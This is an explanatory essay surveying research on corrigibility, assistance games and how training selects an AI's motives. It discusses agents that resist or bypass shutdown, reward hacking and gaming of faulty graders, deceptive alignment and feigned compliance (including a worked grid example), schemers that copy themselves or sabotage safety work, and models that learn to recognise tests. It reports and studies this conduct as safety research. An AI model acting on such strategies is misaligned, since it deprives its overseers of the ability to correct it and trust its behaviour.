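*CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives a small example. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name for assistance games, and an agent is *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or switch it off. In the example, the game lasts 100 rounds and the robot has two possible actions, worth −1 and +1 each time. The robot proposes the bad action, and the human tells it to shut off. It should comply if the game has only one round, but with 99 rounds left it does better to stay on, do nothing for the moment, and propose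 the other action next. The essay fixes this case by letting the human say "wait" as well as "shut off", so that an order to shut off means that no available action is worth taking.

An agent that stops deferring does no harm if it has learned the right goal, since it would then serve people better by staying on than they could serve themselves. Even then, it has some reason to defer, because the human may know facts about the world that it lacks, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out. The danger is an agent that has learned all it can and settled on the wrong goal. People would then most need the off switch, but the agent would assign no value to their using it.

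In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) argues that even an agent with a benevolent goal would see oversight as a hindrance if it regarded the goal as settled and ignored the chance that an override might correct its mistakes. A goal of maximising human welfare would stop the agent from getting rid of people, but would do much less to stop it from influencing the few who hold the off switch, because their welfare is a tiny part of the total. Clark adds that an agent uncertain of its goal would instead have an incentive to preserve oversight, given the off-switch game's conditions on human rationality.

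### Errors in the prior and in the model of the person

Designers can give an agent the wrong prior (its initial probabilities for the possible goals) or the wrong model of how people behave, and the agent can't detect the mistake by its own standards.

Suppose the assistant estimates a 0.98 probability that replacing the median functions is good, when the true figure for users like this one is 0.6. It correctly estimates that the user errs 10% of the time. It calculates that acting is worth 9.4 and deferring 8.8, so it acts. In fact, acting is worth −2 and deferring would have been worth 4.6. A wrong estimate of the user's reliability can also make the assistant act when it should defer. If 0.98 is correct and the user errs only 1% of the time, deferring is worth 9.7, but an assistant that estimates the error rate at 10% will still act without asking. The average loss is only 0.3, but it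 comes from the rare cases in which the user would have prevented a loss of 20.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, studied a mistake in the payoff function. The system chooses between a safe action worth 1 to the human and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. One time in ten, the programmers have made a sign error and the system uses 2 + 52θ instead. It then values the risky action at either 2 or 54, so it prefers that action whatever it believes about θ. An order to shut down can only change that belief, so it has no effect on the system's choice. In 5% of games the sign is wrong and θ is 1, and the human loses 50. These losses average 2.5 per game across all games, more than the human can gain in the remaining games, however they give orders.

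Carey tried several repairs. When the programmers hard-coded the system to obey a shutdown order, the human's expected payoff was positive again, at 0.9. But a faulty system avoided the state in which the shutdown button worked if it could. A large reward for shutting down made the system shut down even when it had no fault. A reward equal to what the system would otherwise have earned removed its reason to resist, but even a trivial gain from avoiding the button brought the failure back.

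According to Carey, a wrong prior would cause the same problems. A shutdown button is meant to work when everything else has failed, but the off-switch theorem covers only systems whose prior and payoff function are free of errors. Carey would rather rely on a small module that engineers can verify separately, in a system that has no incentive to remove it.

Milli and colleagues compared the effects of two errors in the robot's model. When the model left out features of the situation that the human cared about, the robot obeyed less than it should have, and sometimes did worse than a blindly obedient one. This is because the robot treats an order as a human mistake if no goal it can represent would justify the order. When the model included irrelevant features, the robot obeyed more than necessary but still ended up doing as well as possible.

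Milli and colleagues also found that misjudging how rational the human is can change the best strategy for a robot whose model is otherwise correct, because it changes how much weight orders get against the prior. A robot that ignored its prior and picked the goal that best explained the orders so far behaved the same however rational it assumed the human to be. They used this simpler robot to look for features missing from its model. It obeyed its first ten orders while tracking how often it would have followed them anyway, and if that rate was too low, it kept obeying. Carey replied with an example of a robot that can't distinguish a good action from a bad one. It predicts the human's choices perfectly, passes the check, and then always takes the bad action.

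### Private information

An assistant with the right payoff, the right prior and a perfectly rational human may still bypass the off switch if it knows something the human doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, show this with a user who wants to delete some files. The user's operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the assistant doesn't know which. The assistant has code written for either the old version or the new one, and the user doesn't know which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code pays:

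| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the user has to decide without knowing whether the code is old or new. On version 1.0 the code is worth −1 on average, so the user refuses. On version 2.0 it is worth +2 on average, so the user agrees. This yields 1 on average, but the pair do better if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. Old code then yields (3 − 1) / 2 = 1 on average. New code yields 5 on version 2.0 and 0 on version 1.0, where the user refuses it. The overall average rises to 1.75, and Garber and colleagues show that no other strategy does as well.

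If the assistant could say which code it had, the user could make every decision correctly and the pair would earn 2. More generally, the assistant can defer without any loss if the user knows everything it knows. Between these extremes, the effects are harder to predict. Garber and colleagues found games in which giving the human more information, or the assistant less, made the assistant defer less often under the best strategy. Allowing limited communication could also reduce deference. *Human Control* (2023) lists conditions under which an assistance-game agent is sure to shut down when it should, including that the agent knows what the human has observed.

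The file-deletion assistant does nothing wrong by the user's standards, because running old code without asking raises the user's expected payoff. But the user can't easily tell it apart from an assistant that bypasses approval because its goal is wrong. Both act alone, based on something the user can't see.

### Keeping the uncertainty broad

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and one of the inventors of assistance games, proposes building machines whose uncertainty about the true objective makes them more deferential. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports Russell's exchange on this with Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The essay illustrates Yudkowsky's side with an agent that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour, and so has a reason to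 consult people, but only about the colour.

Russell answers that an agent could be this sure of something so wrong only if its prior gave zero probability to everything else people might want. A sensible design starts with a weak prior over a very wide range of goals and narrows it gradually. As long as the agent could still learn something, it acts cautiously, asks permission and keeps observing. It doesn't need to find exactly the right goal. If the prior leaves out the true goal but includes one that gives people 99.9% of what they could have had, people are probably still far better off than they would be by their own efforts. Russell sees no problem with an agent that resists shutdown merely to keep observing, if the observing is guaranteed to be harmless. If it isn't, the agent has a reason to ask about that too.

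Yudkowsky replies that an agent stops investigating when further evidence isn't worth gathering, which can happen long before it is certain, and that the agent can predict when it will stop. He also expects any learning rule people currently know how to write to converge on something far from human values. The essay concludes that the disagreement is about whether the agent could end up with a wrong model that nothing can correct.

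The simulations by Milli and colleagues support Russell on one point, since models with too many features erred towards obedience and still reached the best result. But those models contained the true goal. Carey's sign error lies outside the range of goals the system considers, so more uncertainty within that range would not help. Carey also doubts that anyone could compute with a prior broad enough to cover everything that might matter. An agent may also be unable to learn some things however much it observes. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, model an assistant that learns from a person's choices between pairs of options. These choices show which option the person prefers but not by how much, and the decision to defer depends on the size of the gains and losses. Russell's reply therefore works against the paperclip example, but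 whether it works more widely depends on whether designers can write a prior that includes something close enough to the truth, and nobody has shown how to check that.

Another reply is that complete deference isn't worth having. A researcher who advised on the LessWrong essay comments that an assistant that asked permission before every small action would be unbearable, and that it would be better if it asked only when it was really unsure, provided its uncertainty was well calibrated. This is a fair account of what most users want, but it doesn't help with Carey's case, in which the assistant's uncertainty is badly calibrated.

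A more radical answer is to make deference independent of the agent's uncertainty about the task. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), gives the agent five separate objectives in strict order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the off switch accessible, telling the truth, limiting side effects and, last, doing the task. A gain on a lower objective can never make up for a loss on a higher one. Nayebi proves that an agent with this ranking defers in the one-round partially observable game, and extends the result to longer games. Nayebi also proves that an agent maximising the discounted total of a single reward can't meet all the standard criteria for corrigibility across a broad class of environments.

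### A payoff by definition and a payoff from training

In all of these models, the researchers specify what the agent maximises. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state that the robot's goal is "by design" to maximise the human's utility, and Nayebi specifies the agent's five objectives in the same way. The theorems describe how an agent with the specified payoff would behave, but not how to produce one.

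Developers could train a neural network in the off-switch game using a simulator that chooses the user's goal θ, computes U from it, and gives the network U as its reward whenever the change goes ahead. With the original probabilities, a network that always acts earns an average of −2 per round and one that defers earns 6, so training would favour deferring. The resulting network could be an intent-follower, a reward-seeker that relies on the user's refusals to avoid losing reward, or a set of trained habits, and each would earn the same average of 6.

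Suppose the reward comes from a grader that inspects the finished program and overlooks the parts that broke. It still gives 10 when the change is good, but it gives 5 when the change is bad and the user loses 20. For a network that aims for reward, acting is now worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8, while deferring is still worth 6 because the user blocks the bad changes, so the network will act without asking. The off-switch theorem does not rule this out, because it is about an agent that maximises U and this network maximises the grader's reward. The theorem's two conditions otherwise seem to hold, since the user makes no mistakes and the network is still just as unsure about what the user wants. An agent that maximised U would still get −2 from acting and 6 from deferring, so it would ask.

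The Astral Codex Ten essay makes the same point against assistance games in general, arguing that training by reward has no obvious place to insert an instruction such as "be uncertain about what people want, and maximise that". Russell objects that this is true only of systems based purely on deep learning. AlphaZero's search, for example, has an objective that the programmers specify. Yudkowsky grants that such systems can appear to pursue simple goals in artificial environments that their programmers fully understand, as long as later conditions are no more varied than training. But he doubts that anyone can specify a goal about the outside world this way. AssistanceZero fits both Russell's description and Yudkowsky's, since it has built-in search and operates in simulated houses. Neth concedes more generally that nothing in the transformer, the standard design for language models, obviously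 corresponds to a rule like maximising expected utility.

Inferring θ more accurately doesn't close this gap. *Am I understanding the problem of fully updated deference correctly?*, a forum post on Arbital's argument, calls learning people's true goals the easy step, because even a permanently misaligned agent would have its own uses for that knowledge. With the faulty grader, a reward-seeking network that accurately predicts the user's refusals can use those predictions to decide when not to ask.

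## How training can replace intent with the grader's judgment

When a grader makes mistakes, a network scores higher by predicting the grader than by serving the user. It might serve the user anyway if it has already learned a good model of what people want and gets too little data to learn the grader's mistakes. In *Alignment By Default* (2020), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that ordinary training could produce an aligned system this way, and put the chance at about 10%.

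### Intent as a shortcut to predicting feedback

Wentworth's argument begins with pretraining, in which a network learns to predict a large body of data before anyone gives it feedback. No network can track every molecule in a forest, and hardly any of that detail affects anything far away, so networks learn to use summaries such as "tree". Researchers have often found a single neuron, or a simple pattern across a few neurons, that responds to such a concept. Wentworth calls these concepts *natural abstractions*. "Human" is probably one of them, and human values would be part of it roughly as branching patterns are part of "tree". Wentworth gave a 70% chance that networks trained for prediction end up with a simple representation of human values.

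Developers then train the network on feedback about what people want. The feedback is a proxy, since raters overlook things and make mistakes. The network could predict it in detail by modelling what raters notice and where they go wrong. But the network already has a concept of what people value, which predicts much of the feedback with little further learning. If it relies on that concept instead, it ends up aiming at what people value despite the flawed feedback. Wentworth describes this as using a model of human values "as a proxy for our proxy".

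For this to work, the data must be good enough to show that the concept is useful, but noisy enough to hide how the feedback arises. Wentworth allows that there may be no data that meets both conditions. With most objectives used in practice, even a little data would reveal the difference between the concept and the process that produces the feedback. Developers might still find a suitable objective by trial and error, keeping the systems that seem to do what they want. But this selects for systems that seem to work, which Wentworth expects to be the main way the plan fails. Wentworth puts the chance of success at 10–20% if human values have a simple representation. Multiplying by the 70% chance that they do gives 7–14%, or about 10% overall. For the long term, Wentworth suggests perhaps half that.

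Wentworth's essay is about human values in general, whereas a user who wants a median function has a much narrower intent. He notes that the argument carries over to other tasks, because a system could use its model of human values to fill in what the task description leaves out. Later language models support the first half of the argument better than the second. OpenAI's o3, for example, had a usable concept of intent but kept hacking.

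One objection is that a network that predicts people well will also have concepts of what people *say* they value, probably a separate one for each of several groups. Feedback consists of what people say, so one of these concepts is likely to fit it better than the concept of what they actually value. Wentworth agreed, and gave this as the reason for the low estimate. The remaining hope is that natural abstractions are sparse, so that few rival concepts lie close to human values. But a coding assistant has an obvious rival concept, that of what tests usually check, which it probably learned well from the many software tests in its pretraining data.

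### How much data it takes to reveal the grader

Suppose a network has to predict whether a grader will pass each of a long series of programs. It could use its concept of intent to predict a pass whenever the program does what the user wants. Or it could reproduce the grader exactly, mistakes included, which takes, say, 1,000 more bits to specify. (A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.) A standard way to choose between such models is to add the bits needed to specify each one to the bits needed to correct its errors, and prefer the smaller total.

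If intent and the grader disagree on a fraction ε of the programs, correcting the intent model costs on average

H(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

bits per program. For ε = 5%, this comes to about 0.286 bits. The exact model needs no corrections, so it wins once the other model's corrections add up to more than 1,000 bits, which happens after 1,000 / 0.286 ≈ 3,500 programs. If the disagreement is only 0.1%, the corrections cost 0.0114 bits per program and the exact model wins after about 88,000. The table adds two variations.

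| Disagreement between intent and grader | Verdicts reversed at random | Extra cost of modelling the grader | Programs before the grader model wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 1,000 bits | 3,500 |
| 0.1% | None | 1,000 bits | 88,000 |
| 5% | 20% | 1,000 bits | 18,000 |
| 5% | None | 50 bits | 175 |

Random errors widen Wentworth's window. If a fifth of the verdicts are reversed at random, neither model can predict which ones. The exact model's advantage then falls to about 0.056 bits per program, and five times as many programs are needed to detect it.

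But graders often go wrong for a reason. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with their beliefs about how to get it. A reviewer who thinks short programs are easier to maintain may give points for shortness even when the shorter program is harder to maintain. A network can learn a regular mistake like this with little information, because it can keep its concept of intent and add an exception instead of copying the whole grader. If the exception takes 50 bits to describe, it saves that many bits after 175 programs. A network that already has a concept close to the grader's judgment also has little to learn, as in the objection to Wentworth.

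### Reporting the truth or predicting what people will believe

A similar choice arises when people ask an AI system questions and can't always check the answers. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a system that guards a diamond. Its neural network predicts what a camera will show after each sequence of actions, and the system carries out sequences whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some of these sequences would leave the diamond missing and the camera showing a false picture of it. To predict the footage correctly, the network must in some sense register both facts. The developers therefore add a *reporter*, a part of the network that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?", and train it on simple cases where people are sure of the answer.

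Training could produce either of two reporters. A *direct translator* translates what the network has worked out about the room into human terms. A *human simulator* predicts what a person would believe after watching the footage and gives that as its answer. If a thief takes the diamond and fools the camera so well that no one watching could tell, the translator answers that the diamond is gone and the simulator answers that it is safe. The person asking wants to know whether the diamond is still there, so the translator follows their intent, while the simulator follows the judgment of whoever grades the answers.

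In the simple cases, both reporters give the same answers. If people label every case correctly, both get a perfect score, so something other than the data must determine which one training produces. If people mislabel a case, the simulator reproduces the mistake and scores higher.

Christiano and colleagues looked for ways to make training more likely to produce the translator than the simulator when the labels are perfect. They considered penalising complicated reporters, because the simulator has to contain a model of human reasoning. But the translator grows more complicated as the network's model of the world becomes more detailed and less like ours, while the simulator stays the same size, so the penalty eventually favours the simulator. They also considered penalising reporters that use a lot of computation. The translator can reuse conclusions the network has already reached, but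 the simulator may still need less computation if the human reasoning it has to imitate is easy. Checking for consistency between answers could expose a simulator that reports a theft in one scene and misses it in a nearly identical one, but a more elaborate simulator could learn to give answers that pass the checks.

None of these methods meets the researchers' standard of working in every case they could imagine. That standard is demanding, and a method that fails it might still do well on real networks. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a solution meeting the standard exists.

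Their treatment of labelling errors resembles the calculation in bits, but it is much stricter. If 10,000 examples are enough to teach the honest reporter, they say, training can tolerate only an error rate well below 1 in 10,000, which means the data probably contains no errors at all. With a head start of 1,000 bits, training would still favour the intent model in the illustration at an error rate of about 1.3% over as many examples. The stricter figure is safer to plan with, because nobody knows how large the head start is or which reporter has it. To reduce errors, they suggest penalising an answer only when a person is confident that another is better, training a second AI to point out where a person may have gone wrong, and rechecking or discarding the few examples that have an unusually large effect on the result.

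Any head start that giving the real answer has over predicting people's answers may be small. In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (2021), Christiano notes that a system will naturally learn to predict people's answers if its task already involves predicting people. Language model pretraining fits that description fairly well. *A problem and three ideas* (2021) adds that a model of the real answer and a model of the human answer would share almost all of their computation, so the difference between them could be easy to learn.

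Better labels can't remove the problem completely. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove that a training method that responds only to a system's behaviour cannot guarantee an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. In their example, a system answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. The developers have no record of sunshine, so the reward can't depend directly on whether the sun was shining. A system that gives its honest best guess and one that gives the answer the developers would mark as correct can score equally well throughout training, so training on behaviour alone may produce either one. The theorem doesn't establish how likely each outcome is, and it doesn't rule out a guarantee from methods that also examine the system's internal workings.

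### From labels to rewards

In both cases the network receives the grader's answer to every example. Reinforcement learning gives it much less information. If a coding assistant never returns 2 as the median of 1, 2, 3, 4, it never discovers that a faulty test would have rewarded that answer, even after a million tasks. The calculation in bits would add a penalty each time the assistant failed to give the answer the test rewards.

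The training algorithm also strengthens computations according to the size of the reward, rather than by comparing complete explanations of the rewards. A rare mistake by the grader can therefore matter a great deal if exploiting it earns a large reward, and a common one may not matter if the reward is small. Once two ways of working both earn the full reward, the reward no longer favours either. The figures of 3,500 and 88,000 thus carry over only as a rough lesson that frequent, regular mistakes are easier to learn than rare, random ones.

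*Physics of RL* (2026) proposes a simple mathematical model of reinforcement learning. It sorts a system's attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about how to get reward and those that rely on task-specific skills. Either approach can eventually earn the full reward, and each improves faster the more the system uses it. With a single kind of task, reasoning about reward takes over if it earns more at the start and the task-specific skills don't catch up quickly, or if it starts out equal and improves much faster.

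Adding more kinds of task can favor reasoning about reward, because asking what the grader wants is useful in all of them. If such reasoning brings an advantage on average, and carries over between tasks at least as well as the specific skills do, sufficiently varied training makes it dominant even if it was very rare at the start. The rarer it is at the start, the more variety this takes. These results come from equations and simulations, with no language model involved. They also assume that getting better at a task in the ordinary way doesn't help a system that reasons about reward, which the essay itself calls probably unrealistic.

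### The behavioral selection model

Mallen and Shlegeris's *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* offers a more general way to work out which motives training strengthens. It represents training as a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. For their coding agent, the main chain runs as follows:

1. The agent's actions affect how many tests pass and what score the reward model gives.
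2. These determine the reward for the task.
3. The reward determines how much influence the computations behind those actions will have on the finished model.
4. That influence affects what happens after training, such as how much power the model gains and how many paperclips it can make.

To predict how training will affect a motive, we find its aim on the graph and ask whether a model that pursued that aim competently would get itself selected. Suppose a model's motive is to get a high reward number in the log files. Passing more tests raises both the logged number and the reward the algorithm uses, so training strengthens the motive. But if the model can edit the log without affecting the real reward, the motive no longer helps it get selected. Whether training favours this motive therefore depends on what the model can do.

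Mallen and Shlegeris find that three kinds of motives do as well as possible on this graph. Fitness-seekers aim at selection or something just before it, while schemers aim at something after it. Kludges combine several aims from earlier in the graph, such as passing every test and pleasing the reward model, in proportions that earn the highest reward.

The graph is a simplification, and in practice each family has weaknesses. A schemer might give up some of its standing to pursue its goal another way, for example by copying itself elsewhere or doing poor work on safety research. It might also mistake a developer's trap for a real opportunity. A kludge can fail on unfamiliar tasks, but its parts only need to fit a narrow range of situations. Researchers at Anthropic produced a model that cared about reward hacking in coding contexts and behaved well in chat.

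Intent-following is not one of the three, because it loses reward wherever a test is faulty or the reward model scores flattery higher. More training doesn't recover that reward. Mallen and Shlegeris expect the problem to grow as companies train on harder tasks, where the right behaviour is harder to reward. Developers can improve the grader, or they can use inoculation prompting, which changes the instructions during training to permit what the grader rewards.

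Training on a flawed reward doesn't necessarily remove intent-following. A few minor unintended motives might be enough to earn the rest of the reward. For example, an assistant might generally follow the user's intent but habitually satisfy one type of faulty test. This is another form of the 50-bit exception. An intent-follower that cared about how it would behave after training could also earn the maximum reward by passing the faulty tests so that training wouldn't change its aims. The reply to this suggestion, in a discussion below the essay, is that such a system would be worrying even if its aims were good, because it would be resisting correction.

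### Starting points and paths not taken

Besides selection, the model includes what Mallen and Shlegeris call implicit priors, which cover everything else that makes some motives likelier than others. They compare the result to Bayesian inference, in which evidence shifts the initial probabilities but seldom determines the conclusion by itself. A motive that earns slightly less reward can still end up with most of the influence if the priors favored it strongly enough.

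Pretraining may give intent-following a head start. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, suggest that language models learn to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. If developers make the Assistant a character who tries to do what users ask, intent-following already shapes the model's behaviour before reinforcement learning begins. Mallen and Shlegeris agree that pretraining still strongly influences how current models behave, but expect this influence to shrink as companies do more reinforcement learning.

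Other considerations favor different motives. General motives such as reward-seeking and scheming may take fewer parameters to represent than a long list of special cases, but special cases are faster to apply. A reward-seeker also needs one less step of reasoning than a schemer, which must work out why reward serves a later goal. There are far more possible long-term goals than versions of reward-seeking, which might make schemers more likely, but one commenter objects that this count proves nothing without an account of which goals neural networks tend to learn. A schemer that only pursues reward during training might also lose its original goal through disuse and become a reward-seeker. Nobody has measured how strong these effects are in large models, so they are little help in predicting which motive training will produce.

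Limited exploration is a better-supported reason to expect that flawed rewards won't have their full effect, because models don't learn hacks they never try. Order also matters, since a model penalized a few times for a crude hack early on may stop experimenting and never find a subtler version that would have earned reward. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026), from the research group Geodesic, uses a toy model to illustrate such "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which the strategies a system happens to explore first can determine what it finally learns. These dynamics protect intent-following only if the model favors it early in training. If the model finds a rewarded hack in its first tasks, they would strengthen the hack instead. Mallen and Shlegeris concede that their model won't predict much if training depends heavily on such accidents.

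### Selection by developers

Companies also test a model before they release it and change the training if they dislike the results, which can work against motives that the reward favours. In what Mallen and Shlegeris call an honest test, developers credibly offer the model a high reward for doing something harmful or useless. A strict reward-seeker accepts, even if it knows the developers will then try to train the tendency out of it. An assistant that follows its developers' intent should decline. When developers use such tests, strict reward-seeking is no longer one of the best ways for a model to be selected.

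Some of the motives that can survive this testing are worse than reward-seeking. A model that wants influence after release, as an end in itself or for some later goal, has a reason to decline the reward and pass the test. Unless developers can identify such models by other means, testing may leave competent schemers in place while removing clumsy reward-seekers. Repeated testing can also turn the tests into another grader, because the developers' impression of the model is one more proxy for what they want. If they keep adjusting the training until a model passes, they may teach it to recognise tests and behave well in them, which Mallen and Shlegeris think happened to some extent with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Wentworth had much the same worry about trial and error.

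Testing helps most when it uses evidence that the model can't easily shape. Mallen and Shlegeris suggest that methods for reading a network's internal computations could provide such evidence, because a model has little deliberate control over how those computations look. They doubt that these methods are reliable enough yet to train against.

### Does reward become the aim?

Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that systems trained by deep reinforcement learning will not come to value reward primarily and for its own sake. In Turner's account, reward shapes the network's computations. If a robot receives reward for picking up litter, training strengthens its computations for recognising litter, moving towards it and putting it away, none of which involves the idea of reward. Turner also considers it a mistake to read a reward function as a statement of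 how good each outcome is and then assume that the trained system holds the same values.

The behavioral selection model shares Turner's premise about how reward works, but differs on whether training is likely to strengthen a motive to obtain reward. One of Turner's original arguments was that a system would form its main aims before it knew anything about reward. Turner has since withdrawn that argument, because language models already know about reward from their pretraining data when reinforcement learning starts. They may also have learned the stereotype that clever AIs pursue reward, and may act it out. Since 2022, Turner has come to consider reward-seeking more likely, but still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it spontaneously.

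In support, Turner cites an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead a Claude model step by step towards rewriting its own reward function. The model did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. This is good evidence against a strong general tendency to tamper with reward. Turner acknowledges that the experiment doesn't cover systems that leave the reward function alone and choose whatever they predict will score well.

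Even if Turner is right, training can still replace the user's intent with the grader's judgment. An assistant that has learned to return whatever seems likely to pass the tests may not be trying to increase its reward, but it still gives the user the wrong median. Turner accepts that language models often find unintended ways to meet the stated criteria, but distinguishes this from trying to increase reward for its own sake.

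A 2026 follow-up to the behavioral selection essay explains why a model's motive matters even when the hack looks the same. If a reward-seeker became much more capable, it would look for new ways to obtain reward, possibly by manipulating people or taking power from them. A kludge that fits only the training tasks probably wouldn't pursue strategies different from all those it has practised.

The follow-up also accepts the objection that the original model left out reflection. It compares AI systems to people, who get many of their motives from culture rather than from natural selection among their distant ancestors. Current systems can't yet sustain a culture of their own because they lose coherence over very long contexts and their errors tend to accumulate. If later systems have better memory and communicate more with one another, their motives may keep changing after release, and an assistant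 that still followed human intent at the end of training could later stop doing so.

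## Following intent as a means and as an end

Whether an assistant keeps following intent after training depends partly on whether it did so during training as an end or only as a means. Training might produce either, and an aim that starts as a means might later become an end.

### Building an objective in, or only knowing about it

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) studies trained models that search through possible actions for ones that do well by some objective. That objective may differ from the one used to select the model in training. The training objective matches the user's intent only if the grader does, so let's assume for now that the tests of the median function have no faults.

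With enough training on varied tasks, a capable model will probably come to represent the training objective. Training may make the objective one of the model's goals, by adjusting the weights until the model aims to write working median functions. Or the objective may become only part of the model's knowledge of the world. The model then represents the fact that users want working median functions and that training rewards them, much as it represents the fact that Paris is the capital of France, but it has a different goal. It can acquire this knowledge from its input, without any change to its weights.

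In an intermediate case, the model wants whatever it believes the user wants. When it learns something new about the user, it changes what it pursues without being retrained. The robot in an assistance game works this way. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) cites an illustration from Hubinger in which Jesus Christ values what God values, whereas Martin Luther values doing whatever the Bible says.

Carlsmith doubts that this contrast is clear. Someone who values pleasure also values whatever their picture of the world labels "pleasure", so a built-in aim may be a pointer too. Hubinger replied that aims probably always work more like pointers, and that he presents the built-in case mainly because many people assume it.

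If that is right, what the aim points at matters a great deal. Hubinger (2019) notes in *More variations on pseudo-alignment* that it may point at a proxy. A coding assistant's picture of its situation includes "what the user wants", "what the user will approve of" and "what the tests check", and with good tests the same code satisfies all three. An assistant that aims at approval would keep up with the user's changing wishes, but it would also accept a wrong function if the user would never notice the mistake.

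### Feigned compliance on a grid

A model that has learned what the training objective is but has a different goal may have a reason to act as if it shared the objective. Hubinger and colleagues call this *deceptive alignment*, a form of scheming in which the model performs well so that training won't change its goal.

In their example, a robot starts in the bottom left corner of a 3 × 3 grid. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, at the top left, in as few steps as possible. The robot's own aim is to reach corner B, at the top right, in as many runs as it can. The first two of its five runs are training. If the robot makes a wrong move in either of them, training replaces its aim with reaching A. After the second run, nothing changes its aim. The robot knows all of this.

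| Plan | Run 1 (training) | Run 2 (training) | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Visits to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to B at once | B | A | A | A | A | 1 |
| Comply once, then go to B | A | B | A | A | A | 1 |
| Comply until training ends | A | A | B | B | B | 3 |

The robot gets one visit for every later run if it complies until training ends, but only one visit in total if it attempts one earlier. The advantage of feigning compliance therefore grows the longer people keep using the robot after training.

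Hiding from the robot which run it is in removes most of this advantage. Suppose it goes to B with the same probability p in every run for as long as it keeps its aim. Its expected number of visits is

p + p(1 − p) + 3p(1 − p)²

The first two terms cover a visit to B in run 1 or run 2, after which the robot makes no more visits, and the last covers getting through both runs and then having three free ones. The total is highest when p is 5/9 (about 0.56), which gives about 1.13 visits. Hubinger and colleagues give the best probability as 0.61. The robot would still do best by gambling, but it would gain very little over going to B at once.

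They list three conditions for deceptive alignment:

1. The model's aim extends past the next change to its weights. A robot that cared only about the current run would go straight to B.
2. The model understands that training is selecting it for something, and has some idea what.
3. The model expects the threat of modification to end, either because training stops or because it can do something to stop it. It may be wrong about this and still feign compliance.

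The second condition is now easy to meet. In 2019, the researchers had to imagine an agent that forecasts technology stocks and learns about its own situation from news about AI. By 2023, when Carlsmith asked GPT-4 what deceptive alignment was, it gave a fair summary. The first condition is less certain. Hubinger and colleagues think it is most plausible where the tasks themselves require planning across *episodes*, which are stretches of behaviour that training scores as a unit.

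A model might also meet the conditions without having worked out that feigning compliance would help it achieve its aims. Hubinger considers such a model almost as dangerous as one that is already deceptive, because it could become deceptive after release when it comes across the right information. One commenter replied that a system as capable as a person would already know about deception, that a weaker one couldn't do catastrophic harm, and that early attempts at deception would be clumsy enough for people to catch. Hubinger answered that a model might know about deception and still think it wouldn't work, or might believe that its aims already matched those of its developers. An assistant that aims for approval could easily hold the second belief, since seeking approval and following intent would have led to the same behavior in nearly everything it had done.

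Carlsmith put the overall chance of scheming at about 25%. The estimate is for a goal-directed model that understands its own situation, is somewhat better than people at most things, and was trained with the standard methods of 2023 on long, varied, real-world tasks.

### Whether aims stop changing

If a schemer's aim survived training intact, its good behaviour would remain a means to that aim. Hubinger and colleagues give a reason to expect the aim to survive. Once a model complies fully, it behaves the same way in training whatever its ultimate aim, so reward puts little pressure on that aim. The aim then "crystallizes", changing only through random drift and any general pressure towards simpler or faster computation. A model that pursues both its own aim and the training objective loses some reward, so they expect that as it grows more capable it will either adopt the training objective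 or learn to feign compliance completely.

The outcome then depends on whether training changes the model's aim before the model works out what training rewards. A model whose memory lasts between episodes could work this out quickly. Penalising the model for pursuing its own aim too early may not help, since the penalty might only teach it to pick a better time.

Carlsmith thinks the claim that aims stop changing is too strong. It makes most sense for a mind that stores its aim separately from the machinery for achieving it. In a real network, aims may be bound up with the habits, tastes and patterns of attention that make the network good at its work. Carlsmith imagines an altruist who agrees to stack bricks in a desert for a million years in return for billions to give away at the end. Throughout, a machine adjusts the altruist's brain to make good brick-stacking more likely. It seems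 unlikely that the altruist would change only by getting better at stacking bricks. More plausibly, the altruist would also have learned to love well-laid bricks and feel revulsion at crooked ones.

A second objection, which Carlsmith credits to Katja Grace, is that feigning compliance doesn't stop training from changing a model's aim. If a great many aims would lead a model to feign compliance, training could change a model's aim from making paperclips to making staples without any loss of reward. A model that predicted this would have no reason to comply for the sake of paperclips. But a model that aimed to make staples would stop complying for the same reason, so training would no longer reinforce that aim, and the paperclip aim might survive. Carlsmith doesn't try to resolve this circularity, but guesses that a model that expected such drift would not feign compliance.

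A looser version of the claim, which allows the model's aim to change a little as long as the model still wants the result, is easier to defend. A model that wants paperclips might accept being changed to want blue paperclips, even though it would then have to spend something on paint. It might even comply when it expects large changes, if resisting openly would change it more. Carlsmith points out that this last strategy may fail. If the trillionaire who offered the deal wanted a devoted bricklayer, and the altruist has become one by the end, the altruist's original plans no longer matter.

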